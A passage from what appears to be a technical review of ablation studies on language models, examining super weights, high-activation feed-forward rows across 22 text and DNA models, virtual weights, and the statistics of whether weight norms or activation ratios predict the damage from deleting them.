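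The enrichment factor is nevertheless very large, about a million if the super weight is the only important weight in seven billion. A less speculative figure comes from SqueezeLLM, a compression method that stores the top 0.05% of outlier weights at higher precision. Yu and colleagues checked that this set always includes the super weights, which gives it an enrichment factor of 2,000. But in a model with seven billion weights, the set has 3.5 million members. Size therefore helps narrow the search to the large weights, but it is almost no help in choosing between them.

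A weight adds $W_{\text{down}}[k,i]\,u_i$ to the output, so its size, like the norm of a row, is only one factor in its contribution. A large weight makes an ordinary contribution when the hidden unit's value, $u_i$, is ordinary. The spike search works better because it also uses this value.

Deleting the largest weights also had little effect in a test on newer models. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) deleted the two largest down-projection weights in each of five models, three of them from the Llama 3 family, and perplexity changed by less than 0.2% in each. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, which has known super weights. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse from deleting super weights does not occur in all language models. Their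 evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't run the spike search on these five models, which may have super weights that are not among the two largest weights.

### How many there are, and what the search could miss

The published directory lists 21 super weights in nine models, all in down-projections. Llama-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B have one each, Llama-13B and OLMo-1B have two each, Llama-30B has three, OLMo-7B has four and Phi-3-mini has six. One of OLMo-7B's is in layer 24 of 32, although Yu and colleagues say that super weights are always in an early layer.

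Weights listed for the same model often work together. All four in OLMo-7B write to coordinate 269 of the residual stream. The six in Phi-3-mini connect one hidden unit in layer 2 and another in layer 4 to the same three output coordinates. Subramanian and colleagues deleted listed weights in groups: both in OLMo-1B, all six in Phi-3-mini and two of the four in OLMo-7B. Perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in each model, but deleting weights together does not show that each one is critical by itself.

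The directory is probably incomplete. The search covers only down-projections, and it can find a weight only if there is a spike on both sides of it, so it would miss a critical weight that acts through many moderate activations. From the second round onwards, the search runs on a model that the first deletion has already broken. Nobody has checked the result exhaustively, since deleting seven billion weights one at a time would take more than two centuries at one second per run. Random sampling helps little with events this rare, because even if 3,000 randomly chosen weights all proved harmless, the share of important weights could still be as high as 0.1%, or seven million weights.

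Subramanian and colleagues provide some evidence that the directory may be incomplete. They ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weight positions produced the largest spikes. Nine positions, spread over layers 1 to 12 of 16, appeared every time. The directory lists only two for this model, both in layer 1, so it does not list at least seven of the nine. Those seven could be super weights that the original search overlooked or harmless weights that always produce a spike. Deleting each one would show which it is, but the reported deletions cover only the two listed weights. At the level of rows, Tzanakakis and colleagues found a layer with a second catastrophic row that a search for one candidate per model would miss.

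Spikes can also be false positives. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) applied the search to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. The original code proposes a candidate weight when activations above 50 occur at both the input and the output of the same down-projection. All four models had candidates, but only Qwen3-MoE lost the ability to write coherent text when Wesel deleted them. Some spikes appeared with the demonstration prompt but not in an average over 100 varied prompts. Others remained after the deletions, but only at the input or only at the output, so the search could not trace them to a weight. This source is a company blog post with a small benchmark check, so it deserves less confidence than the papers. It does suggest that the search's precision varies between architectures and that each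 candidate needs its own ablation.

### Single-weight ablations in sparse transformers

We can learn little about intermediate effects from one catastrophic weight and a group of 7,000 harmless ones. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled many non-zero weights from the feed-forward layers of four small transformers, deleted them one at a time, and measured the change in mean loss on text. Two of the models are weight-sparse, meaning that training forced about 98% or 99% of their weights to exactly zero. One of these processes Python code and the other simple stories. The other two models are dense: Pythia-70m and a counterpart of the story model with the same architecture.

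In all four models, the absolute effects span about four orders of magnitude, from around $10^{-3}$ nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) to below $10^{-6}$, where measurement noise dominates. The sparse models have a substantial number of weights with effects of at least $10^{-4}$, while the dense story model has very few and the Pythia sample has none. Even the strong effects are small compared with that of Llama-7B's super weight, whose deletion added 5.4 nats. In the code model, which has a baseline loss of 2.34, an increase of 0.001 is a relative rise of 0.04%.

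A weight with a small average effect can have a large effect on a few tokens. One weight in the code model has an average effect of 0.00042 nats, and nearly all of it falls on the keywords "import" and "from". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this by deleting the weight everywhere except at those two words, which brought the loss back to its original level. They used a language model to propose simple rules for when each weight matters and kept only those that worked on fresh text. They found such rules for 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in the sparse code model and 9.6% in the sparse story model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the two dense models. The measured importance of a weight like this depends heavily on the test text, so the import weight would look unimportant in a sample without import statements.

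The study does not test whether larger weights have larger effects. A ranking by size would do well on these sparse models simply because zero weights have no effect. If 99% of a model's weights are zero, every weight with any effect is in the non-zero 1%, so size has an enrichment factor of 100 at that cutoff, and no ablation is needed to show it. The published effects alone cannot show whether size predicts effect among the non-zero weights.

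### Virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, do compare size with effect, although for a different kind of weight. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. When it reads token $a$, it adds an embedding vector $e_a$ with 256 coordinates to the residual stream. At the end, it computes the score of each possible next token $b$ by multiplying the stream by another vector, $o_b$. The direct contribution of $a$ to the score of $b$ is therefore

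$$w_{ab}=o_b\cdot e_a .$$

This number is a virtual weight. The model behaves as if a connection of that strength ran from $a$ to $b$, although it stores no such weight. There are about 16.8 million such pairs, but the vectors that determine their virtual weights contain only 2.1 million parameters. Training therefore cannot set each virtual weight independently, and some take values that serve no purpose. Turner and colleagues call these interference weights. After replacing the feed-forward layer with a trained approximation made of more interpretable units, they also calculated virtual weights for the attention and feed-forward parts of the model, obtaining 331 million in total.

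They score each virtual weight in two ways. Helpfulness is the average change in loss when one removes the weight, so it is a signed effect size in nats. Effectiveness estimates how far removal shifts the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that feeds directly into the score of token $b$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_b(1-p_b)\right],$$

where $s$ is the activation at the source of the connection and $p_b$ is the probability the model gives to $b$. Size enters as $w^2$. The expectation depends on the text, and it is close to zero if the source is rarely active or if $b$ is never a plausible continuation when it is.

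The token "IN", in capitals, shows how much the text-dependent factor matters. Its largest virtual weight points to "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. Removing this weight would lower the loss slightly, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from the same token. Across all the weights from "IN" to the output, the median size is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Squaring the difference in size accounts for only a factor of about nine, so most of the variation in effectiveness has to come from the text-dependent factor. Size should therefore correlate weakly with effect, and Turner and colleagues do find a weak relationship between size and helpfulness for this token. Size is a better guide in other cases, such as a unit that responds to Chinese text. Its largest virtual weights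 are on fragments of Chinese characters, and they are very helpful.

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 virtual weights, chosen at random from the whole model, on a billion tokens. About 48% had a positive average, although many of these were too close to zero to distinguish from noise. The most helpful 2.4% of the sample supplied 90% of the total positive helpfulness. That share corresponds to about eight million weights in the full model, compared with one super weight in seven billion. However, a random sample of this size would almost certainly miss a handful of extreme outliers. A second sample of 1,111 weights deliberately over-represented the most effective ones. In this sample, the most helpful weight in each part of the model had at least ten times the effect of the most harmful one, and the weights with the highest effectiveness were all helpful. Ranking the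 same weights by size separated helpful from harmful in some parts of the model but not in others.

Effectiveness also did better than size in a pruning test. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by 0.011 nats, or 0.3%, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats, or 2%. Removing the same number of the smallest weights raised the loss more at every level tested. But effectiveness has no sign, and weights in its middle range include both helpful and harmful ones, so it cannot replace the ablation that measures helpfulness.

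## A census of high-activation rows in 22 models

Yu and colleagues found super weights in nine text-generating models. Tzanakakis and colleagues asked whether strong activations also mark important rows in other kinds of model, and whether such a row's weights predict how much deleting the row harms the model. They tested one row in each of 22 models. Ten are text decoders, which predict the next token, and six are text encoders, which fill in masked tokens. The other six are four decoders and two encoders trained on DNA sequences.

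### One candidate and ten controls per model

For 16 of the models, the researchers ran each model once on a short input, calculated the activation ratio of every row in every layer, and took the row with the highest ratio, provided it was at least 5. They had chosen the other six rows earlier, by raw activation size. Three of those six, in Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B, contain super weights published by Yu and colleagues. The highest ratio in the DNA model Evo2-7B was only 2.22, so it is not among the 22.

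The researchers chose each candidate row using a single input. When they tried 24 more inputs in 20 of the models, each candidate had the largest activation in its layer every time.

They fixed all the candidates before measuring any effects. They then took two sets of five control rows from each candidate's layer, one chosen at random and the other made up of the rows with the largest norms, excluding the candidate. They halved ($\varepsilon=0.5$) and deleted ($\varepsilon=1$) each row, one row at a time, and recorded the relative change in loss, $R_\varepsilon$, each time. For each model and each set of controls, the gap is the candidate's effect minus the median of the five control effects.

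Relative changes in loss are not fully comparable between the models. In GENERator-EUK-3B, a DNA decoder, deleting the candidate raises the loss from 6.385 to 8.754 nats, an increase of 37%. The same absolute increase would be 95% in a text model with a baseline of 2.5 nats. A ranking of the 22 candidates by relative change in loss therefore partly reflects the models' baseline losses.

The results also depend on the rule for choosing candidates. In OLMo-7B, the published row is in layer 1 and has the second-highest activation ratio, behind a row in layer 2. Deleting the published row raised the loss by 111.8%, while deleting the layer 2 row raised it by 2.4%. If Tzanakakis and colleagues had used the ratio to choose the row in every model, OLMo-7B would have been a mild case instead of a catastrophic one.

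### The row's bilinear operator

The norm that defines the second set of controls depends on the gate and up projections as well as on the row itself. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the weights of hidden unit $i$ in the gate and up projections, and let $d_{ki}$ be its weight in row $k$ of the down-projection. For an input $h$, row $k$ produces

$$y_k=\sum_i d_{ki}\,\sigma(a_i\cdot h)\,(b_i\cdot h).$$

When the gate value is large and positive, $\sigma(x)$ is close to $x$. Replacing $\sigma(a_i\cdot h)$ with $a_i\cdot h$ throughout gives

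$$y_k\approx h^\top U_k\,h,\qquad U_k=\sum_i d_{ki}\,a_i b_i^\top .$$

The square matrix $U_k$ is the row's bilinear operator. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) derived it in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* to explain massive activations, the extreme values that a few coordinates of the residual stream take at a few tokens. They checked the approximation in the layers of Llama 2 7B that create and remove these values, and found that the gate function did not change the direction or length of its input much at the affected tokens. The approximation is worse at other tokens, so $U_k$ is a less accurate description of the row's ordinary behaviour. It is exact only in layers without a gate function, which *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) examines.

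The Frobenius norm of $U_k$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. One can calculate it from dot products without writing out the matrix:

$$\lVert U_k\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j} d_{ki}\,d_{kj}\,(a_i\cdot a_j)(b_i\cdot b_j).$$

The terms with $i\neq j$ can greatly affect the norm. Suppose two hidden units have identical gate and up weights, each of length 1, and the row gives them weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the norm is 0. Keeping only the terms with $i=j$ would give $\sqrt2$.

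The second structural proxy, $q_1$, measures concentration. If $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $U_k$, then

$$q_1=\frac{s_1^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

When $q_1=1$, the operator is a single product, $U_k=s_1\,p\,q^\top$, and the output, $s_1(p\cdot h)(q\cdot h)$, depends only on the input's components along $p$ and $q$. Doubling all the weights in a row doubles the norm and changes the effect of deleting the row, but it leaves $q_1$ unchanged, so there is little reason to expect $q_1$ alone to predict the size of an effect.

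Both proxies distinguish the candidates from ordinary rows. The random controls had 3% to 8% of the candidate's norm, and in every model the candidate was more concentrated than all five of them, with a median difference in $q_1$ of 0.935. But concentration barely distinguishes the candidates from other large rows. The median difference in $q_1$ between the candidate and the most concentrated of the five top-norm controls was 0.014, and in seven models at least one of those controls was more concentrated than the candidate.

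### Most candidates beat their controls

The table summarises the effects across the 22 models. The intervals are 95% bootstrap intervals for the median gap.

| | 50% suppression | Full deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate exceeds median random control | 18 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Candidate exceeds median top-norm control | 20 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| Median gap to random controls | +0.60% | +0.88% |
| Interval for that gap | +0.23% to +3.06% | +0.61% to +111.78% |
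| Median effect of top-norm controls | +0.035% | +0.110% |

The effect of deleting a candidate ranged from −0.79% in one model to +698.87% in SmolLM2-1.7B. The median gap of 0.88% summarizes this spread poorly, and the interval beside it is more informative. Tzanakakis and colleagues computed the interval by drawing 22 models with replacement and taking the median gap, 5,000 times. The median of such a sample reaches the seventh-largest original gap about one time in 40, so the upper limit lies close to that gap and the lower limit close to the seventh-smallest. This means that deletion more than doubled the loss in about seven models, raised it by 0.6% or less relative to the controls in about seven, and had an effect between these in the other eight or so.

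With 50% suppression, the seventh-largest gap was only about 3%. The seventh-largest gap may not belong to the same model in both cases, but the contrast is far greater than a parabola allows. If damage followed a parabola, halving a row would do at least a quarter of the damage of deleting it.

Exceeding a control is a weaker condition than being important, since a gap of 0.01% is enough to exceed it. At a threshold of a 1% rise in loss, between 7 and 11 of the 22 candidates are important, a precision of 32% to 50%. The base rate is less certain because there were only 110 random controls. The typical control had almost no effect, but even if none reached the threshold, up to 2.7% of ordinary rows could still be important. In that case the enrichment factor would be at least about 12 and could be far higher.

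In explaining how they chose the candidates, Tzanakakis and colleagues write that deleting the chosen row in DNABERT-2, a DNA encoder, lowered the loss by 13.2%. That is well below the −0.79% they give as the minimum of the range, and it contradicts their statement that deleting this row did far more damage than deleting a top-norm control. If −13.2% is correct, there may be only 19 wins over random controls instead of 20.

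### How much the sign test supports

Twenty wins out of 22 would be very unlikely by luck. If the candidate were no different from the five random rows, each of the six would be equally likely to take any place in the order of damage. The candidate exceeds the median of the other five whenever it is among the top three of the six, so it wins half the time by chance. The probability of at least 20 wins is then

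$$\frac{\binom{22}{20}+\binom{22}{21}+\binom{22}{22}}{2^{22}}=\frac{254}{4{,}194{,}304}\approx0.00006,$$

or 0.00012 for a two-sided test. For the 18 wins at 50% suppression, the one-sided probability is 0.002.

This calculation treats the models as 22 independent trials, but they belong to only 12 families. They include four Qwen2.5 models, three each from SmolLM2, EuroBERT and GENERator, and two ModernBERT models. Models from the same developer usually share an architecture and much of their training data, so their candidates may well succeed or fail together. A strict correction counts each family once, as a loss if any member lost. The two losses at full deletion then count against at most two families, which leaves at least 10 wins in 12. The probability of that by chance is 0.02.

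Yu and colleagues reported the three published rows because deleting a single weight in each one ruins the model, so these rows were certain to do well. Dropping them leaves at least 17 wins in 19 models, with a probability of 0.0004. Making both corrections leaves seven wins in nine families and raises the probability to 0.09.

The family correction overstates the dependence, because models in one family do not always agree. Against the top-norm controls, the candidates in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B lost at full deletion, while those in the two other Qwen2.5 models won. Enrichment is still the best-supported claim in the census, but the evidence for it is weaker than the sign test's p-value of 0.00006 would imply. The test does not measure the size of each win, so it provides no evidence about calibration.

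### The largest norm and the next five

Tzanakakis and colleagues describe the top-norm rows as magnitude-matched controls. Because these rows did little damage, they conclude that activations reveal important rows that a ranking by weight size misses. But in 21 of the 22 models, the candidate itself has the largest norm in its layer. The exception is GENERator-PROK-1.2B, where two of the controls have larger norms.

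A researcher who already knew the right layer could therefore have found the candidate in 21 models by deleting the row with the largest norm. The norm does almost exactly as well as the activations at $k=1$ but badly at $k=6$, because the next five rows typically raise the loss by only about 0.1% when deleted. If none of those five is important, precision and the enrichment factor both fall to a sixth of their values at $k=1$, while recall stays the same. Testing the norm ranking with the candidate excluded measures only how the norm performs after its first choice.

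The activations identified the layer, which is a large part of the search. Llama-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 rows each, so taking the row with the largest norm in each layer would leave 32 candidates instead of one. The census does not test whether norms could also have identified the layer, but the results of Sun and colleagues suggest that they might in Llama models. In Llama 2 7B, exceptionally large operator norms occur only in one early feed-forward layer, which creates the massive activations, and one late layer, which cancels them. Ranking rows across the whole model would then narrow 32 layers to two. Deleting the top few rows of such a ranking in each of the 22 models would test the norm properly and take few additional runs.

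The top-norm controls are also poorly matched to the candidates in size. Their norms range from 3.9% to 133.3% of the candidate's, with a median of 21.7%. If damage were proportional to the norm and a candidate raised the loss by 0.88%, a control with 21.7% of its norm would raise the loss by 0.19%. If damage were proportional to the square of the norm, the control would raise it by 0.04%. The measured median of 0.11% lies between the two. This comparison is rough because the medians may not come from the same models, but the weak effects of the top-norm rows are about what one would expect if only the norm mattered.

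One could match the norms more closely by scaling the candidate row down instead of deleting it. Multiplying a row by $1-\varepsilon$ removes an operator of norm $\varepsilon\lVert U_k\rVert_F$, so multiplying the candidate by 0.783 removes the same norm as deleting a control with 21.7% of the candidate's norm. If the candidate still did more damage, norm alone could not explain the difference.

A control matched by norm may still differ in activation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) gives an example from a model with 51 million parameters, where overall magnitude explained an effect that had seemed specific to one coordinate. The researchers artificially increased the largest coordinate of the residual stream and then continued training, which pulled the coordinate back towards its earlier size. The pull was stronger than for a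 random coordinate matched by norm, but the random coordinate had a much smaller activation. When they instead scaled up the 16 largest coordinates together, so that the token's overall magnitude rose by the same amount, training removed 71% of the excess, compared with 73% for the single coordinate.

Good matches may not exist in a fully trained model. McClendon and colleagues ranked the coordinates of Pythia-410m by size and found that the largest ratio between neighbours in the ranking rose from close to 1 early in training to about 17 by the end. A few coordinates were then far larger than the rest, so no coordinate outside that group was close enough in size to serve as a control.

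### Whether norm or concentration predicts the size of the effect

For the question of size, Tzanakakis and colleagues correlated the effect of full deletion with the candidate's $q_1$ and with its norm divided by the median norm in its layer. The first interval in the table is theirs. The others are approximate and come from the standard formula for a correlation coefficient.

| Proxy | Models | Spearman's $\rho$ | 95% interval |
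|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | all 22 | 0.074 | −0.39 to 0.51 |
| Relative norm | all 22 | 0.441 | 0.02 to 0.73 |
| $q_1$ | 10 text decoders | −0.333 | −0.80 to 0.38 |
| Relative norm | 10 text decoders | −0.042 | −0.65 to 0.60 |

The correlation of 0.441 has a *p*-value of 0.040. Two proxies and two intervention strengths make four possible tests, so a simple correction would require a *p*-value below 0.0125. At 50% suppression, the correlation was 0.348, with a *p*-value of 0.11. The correlation disappeared in the text decoders, which share a task and a test corpus. Tzanakakis and colleagues conclude that the results are evidence against either property being a robust, transferable predictor of effect size.

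It would be safer to conclude that the tests failed to detect a predictive relationship than that none exists. The interval for the norm in the text decoders includes 0.441, so the census can't establish that the relationship is any weaker there than in the full set. A test of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.79 with ten models, or about 0.57 with all 22, so a moderately useful proxy could easily fail both tests.

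The same problem affects their attempt to explain why a top-norm control sometimes did as much damage as the candidate. They correlated how much more damage each candidate did than these controls with the absolute difference between the candidate's $q_1$ and the controls' highest $q_1$. The correlations were 0.311 at 50% suppression and 0.355 at full deletion. Neither is significant, but the data are compatible with correlations from slightly below zero to about 0.65.

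Noise from training may weaken all these correlations. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and the three largest coordinates were different in each. If the identity of the extreme row depends partly on the seed, the damage from deleting it may too. The census includes only one training run per model, so it cannot separate random effects from predictable ones.

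The evidence against calibration is much stronger and doesn't depend on a correlation. Ordinary rows have 3% to 8% of the candidate's norm, so the candidates' relative norms differ by a factor of only about 2.7. If damage grew with the square of the norm, it would differ by a factor of about 7. But the gaps differ by a factor of about 180 even in the middle of the distribution, from about 0.61% for the seventh-smallest to 112% for the seventh-largest. Even if relative norm puts the models in roughly the right order, no single smooth conversion from it to loss is likely to be accurate for all of them.

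### What happens when every candidate is extreme

All 22 candidates are in the census because their activations are extreme, and rows with extreme activations also tend to have large norms. This narrows the range of norms, which tends to weaken any correlation between norm and damage. Psychologists call this range restriction. It occurs, for example, when an employer has test scores for every applicant but performance ratings only for the people it hired.

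Suppose a proxy has a correlation $r$ with the effect over all rows, and suppose that selecting rows by that proxy reduces its standard deviation to a fraction $u$ of its original value. The correlation among the selected rows is then

$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

With $r=0.6$, $r'$ is 0.35 at half the original spread and 0.18 at a quarter. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* gives the rule of thumb of doubling the observed correlation when the spread has halved, which is close to this formula for weak correlations. A test on ten models would detect a correlation of 0.35 only about one time in six.

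Reversing the formula to recover $r$ from the census would be a mistake. The census selected rows by activation, which restricts the norm only indirectly. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* also notes that the usual corrections assume a linear relationship and constant scatter. But ordinary rows nearly all have effects close to zero, while the candidates' effects are scattered over hundreds of percentage points.

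Even a valid correction might not show whether the norm helps predict which of two candidates does more damage. Spearman's coefficient over the 132 rows could be about 0.42 even if the norm only separated the 22 candidates from the 110 random controls and ordered each group at random.

*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* describes what the psychologist Cyril Burt called the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an examination as a means of selection by how well it predicted the order of merit among those it had selected. By the same reasoning, the weak correlations among the candidates are not evidence against using the norm to find important rows, and in 21 of the 22 layers the row with the largest norm was the candidate. The correlations do matter to a researcher who has already found an extreme row and wants to estimate the damage from deleting it. That researcher needs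 the uncorrected correlation among extreme rows, which the census estimates too imprecisely to be useful. Confining it to within 0.2 of zero would take nearly 100 independent models. Deleting many rows in one layer of one model takes far less work, and it keeps the architecture, the test text and the baseline loss the same for every row.

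## Ablating 36 rows within a single layer

Tzanakakis and colleagues ran a test of this kind in two of the 22 models, but varied the activation ratio instead of the norm. They used the layers that contain the census candidates, which are layer 4 of the DNA decoder GENERator-EUK-3B and layer 7 of SmolLM2-1.7B. In each layer they calculated every row's activation ratio, chose 36 rows by their ratios alone, deleted them one at a time and measured the relative change in loss. The rows range from the most extreme in the layer to ordinary ones, and all share one baseline loss.

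### Correlation above and below the threshold

Ablating rows with higher ratios tended to do more damage. Tzanakakis and colleagues then divided the rows at a ratio of 5, the minimum their detector requires of a candidate. The table gives Spearman's coefficient between ratio and damage.

| Rows | GENERator-EUK-3B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 0.454 | 0.625 |
| All except the census candidate | 0.406 | 0.592 |
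| 21 rows with a ratio below 5 | 0.040 | −0.584 |
| 15 rows with a ratio of 5 or more | 0.639 | 0.975 |
| The same 15 except the candidate | 0.556 | 0.969 |

Below the threshold, the ratio does not usefully predict damage. The negative coefficient in SmolLM2 has a *p*-value of 0.005, but the effects it is based on are around 0.001% of the loss. Their order could easily change on a different text, and no practical decision depends on them. Deleting the SmolLM2 candidate did about 540,000 times as much damage as deleting the median row below the threshold, and in GENERator the factor was about 61,000.

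Above the threshold, the ratio ordered the rows well in GENERator and almost perfectly in SmolLM2. Tzanakakis and colleagues call this split exploratory. They fixed the threshold before the sweep, but decided to analyse the two groups separately only after looking at the data. The evidence for two regimes is much weaker in GENERator than in SmolLM2. With so few rows, the 95% interval for GENERator's lower group runs from about −0.4 to 0.5, and a standard test of the difference between 0.040 and 0.639 gives a *p*-value of about 0.06.

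### What the spacing of the sample does to the numbers

The 36 rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of rank, so the sample includes most of the rows at the very top and few of those further down. SmolLM2's layer has 2,048 rows, and this spacing puts the fifteenth sampled row at about rank 35. Roughly 35 rows in the layer therefore have a ratio of 5 or more. Such rows make up 42% of the sample but less than 2% of the layer.

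Precision in the sample is therefore different from precision in the layer. Two of the 36 sampled rows in SmolLM2 (5.6%) had catastrophic effects. If the layer contains no others, the base rate is 0.1%. The spacing was still sensible for studying the top of the list, because 36 rows drawn at random would have included less than one row above the threshold on average.

The spacing also affects the pooled correlation, and can even reverse its sign. Suppose a share $p$ of the rows is above the threshold, and every one of them does more damage than every row below it. For large samples, the coefficient over all rows is then

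$$\rho \approx 1-p^3-(1-p)^3+p^3\rho_{\text{above}}+(1-p)^3\rho_{\text{below}}.$$

With the SmolLM2 coefficients, this comes to 0.68 for $p=15/36$, close to the measured 0.625, and −0.50 for $p=35/2{,}048$. If the 21 low-ratio rows are typical of the rest, deleting every row in the layer would have produced a negative correlation for the same proxy, because the correlation would depend almost entirely on differences of about 0.001%.

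In GENERator, the formula gives 0.78 for the sample, but the measured coefficient is 0.454. The formula's assumption must therefore fail there, so ablating some rows above the threshold does less damage than ablating some rows below it.

### A correlation of 0.975 without calibration

With 15 rows, a coefficient of 0.975 means the squared rank differences add up to 14, compared with 1,120 for a completely reversed order. Yet these 15 include the two SmolLM2 rows from the beginning of the report, whose effects differ by a factor of 130 in the wrong direction. The table shows them with the census candidate, r227 (row 227 of the layer).

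| Row | Rank by ratio | Activation ratio | Rise in loss when deleted | Rise per unit of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r227 | 1 | 3,181.7 | 698.9% | 0.22 points |
| r749 | 2 | 358.6 | 2.2% | 0.006 points |
| r161 | 4 | 63.5 | 287.2% | 4.5 points |

The error barely lowers Spearman's coefficient because r161 is ranked only two places too low. Suppose the sample also includes the row ranked third, and that this row and r749 each belong one place lower. The squared rank differences are then 4, 1 and 1, which alone would lower the coefficient from 1 to 0.989. The drop would be the same if r161 did only slightly more damage than r749.

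The rise in loss per unit of ratio varies more than 700-fold among these three rows, so no single multiplier can convert ratio into damage. A power law that passes through r227 and r749 also fails, because it predicts a rise of only about 0.02% for r161. Any conversion in which a higher ratio means more damage must predict at least as much damage for r749 as for r161, so its prediction for one of the two rows will be wrong by at least 142 percentage points.

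Not every error of this size matters in practice. The model is useless after a rise of either 287% or 699%, so confusing those two would do little harm, but confusing 2.2% with 287% would mean confusing a slightly damaged model with a useless one.

There may be more rows like r161 in this layer, because the sweep skipped about 20 of the roughly 35 rows above the threshold.

### When two detection rules choose different rows

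Instead of using the activation ratio, one can define an extreme activation by choosing the row with the largest absolute output in the whole model, without dividing by the median of its layer. Tzanakakis and colleagues compared the two rules and found that they often give the same coordinate of the residual stream but in different layers. In Llama-7B, the ratio is highest for row 3968 of layer 2, while the absolute output is largest for row 3968 of layer 30. In Mistral-7B, both rules give the same row.

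The late row in Llama-7B may have a different role from the early one. Sun and colleagues found that a late layer in Llama 2 7B cancels the massive activations created earlier, which requires a large output. If row 3968 of layer 30 does the same in Llama-7B, the rule based on absolute output selected the row that removes the spike instead of the row that creates it.

OLMo-7B has three candidate rows, all at coordinate 269. The absolute rule selects the one in layer 30 and the ratio selects the one in layer 2, but deleting the published row in layer 1 did 47 times as much damage as deleting the ratio's choice. The rows in layers 1 and 2 both contain weights from the directory that Yu and colleagues compiled, so a listed super weight can be in a row whose deletion does little harm to an intact model. Their search deletes each weight it finds before looking for the next, so later finds may matter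 mainly once the earlier ones have been deleted.

In DNABERT-2, the census used the row with the largest absolute output, row 603 of layer 5. Deleting it lowered the loss by 13.2%, though this figure conflicts with the census range. Deleting the row with the highest ratio, row 603 of layer 8, raised the loss by 10.7%. The layer 8 row is therefore more important by signed effect, but the layer 5 row is more important by absolute effect. With one case favoring each rule, there is no basis for preferring either.

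The DNABERT-2 case also shows that the ratio depends on how the input is prepared. Row 603 of layer 5 has a ratio of 152.7 when the tokenizer adds its usual special tokens to the DNA sequence. Without them, the ratio is about 1, and the same detector would reject the row as ordinary.

### Deleting rows in pairs

All of these comparisons treat the damage from deleting a row as a fixed property of the row. To test this, Tzanakakis and colleagues deleted the three SmolLM2 rows in pairs. If $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the effects of deleting each row alone and $\Delta_{AB}$ is the effect of deleting both, the interaction is

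$$I_{AB}=\Delta_{AB}-\Delta_A-\Delta_B .$$

It is zero when the effects add up.

| Rows deleted | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| r227 and r161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | −119.5 points |
| r227 and r749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | +71.8 points |
| r161 and r749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | −287.3 points |

Deleting r161 severely damages the model, but deleting r161 and r749 together barely affects it. Subtracting the single effects from the joint effects shows how the effect of r749 depends on which other rows have been deleted. Deleting r749 raises the loss by 2.2% in the intact model and by a further 74 points after r227 has been deleted. After r161 has been deleted, deleting r749 lowers the loss by 285 points, which undoes nearly all the damage. Testing rows only one at a time would make r749 look like a false positive, even though r161 is important only while r749 is present.

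Two deletions would also appear to cancel if a programming error restored a row before the loss was measured. Tzanakakis and colleagues therefore wrote a separate implementation that restores rows from independent copies and checks the intact loss after every restoration. It reproduced all six single and joint effects exactly, the order of deletion made no difference, and the intact loss matched to ten significant figures. These checks make a restoration error very unlikely, but they use the same model and texts, so they don't show that the cancellation occurs in other models or texts.

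The weights of the three rows are also unusual. Among the 200 rows with the largest norms in the layer, r161 and r749 have the most similar directions (cosine 0.395), and r227 and r749 have the most opposed (cosine −0.398). A typical pair has a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Because r161 and r749 are aligned, their outputs tend to rise and fall together, so the cancellation is not simply due to two rows producing opposite outputs. The rows also write to different coordinates, so their effects can cancel only in later computation.

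Tzanakakis and colleagues do not propose a mechanism, but Sun and colleagues' account of massive activations gives one reason to expect interactions. They argue that the rows that create massive activations respond to a shared direction in the input, so several coordinates spike at the same token. The normalisation step before each later layer then rescales the whole vector, so changing one spike alters the relative size of everything else. Nobody has tested whether this explains the results for r161 and r749.

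### Two weak rows in DNABERT-2

The opposite pattern appears in layer 9 of DNABERT-2. Deleting row 264 raised the loss by 0.0218 and deleting row 294 raised it by 0.0064. Deleting both raised it by 2.04, about 72 times the sum. A researcher using a proxy that predicted both single effects perfectly would delete the two rows, expecting almost no harm.

Early pruning methods assumed there were no such interactions. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, point out that Optimal Brain Damage (1989) kept only the diagonal terms of the loss function's second-order expansion. The off-diagonal terms describe how one deletion's effect on the loss depends on another deletion, so the predicted effects are additive without them.

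Would adding those terms be enough? Suppose the loss around the intact model were an exact bowl, with zero slope at the bottom and only second-order terms. The effect of deleting two rows would then have to satisfy

$$\left(\sqrt{\Delta_A}-\sqrt{\Delta_B}\right)^2\le\Delta_{AB}\le\left(\sqrt{\Delta_A}+\sqrt{\Delta_B}\right)^2 .$$

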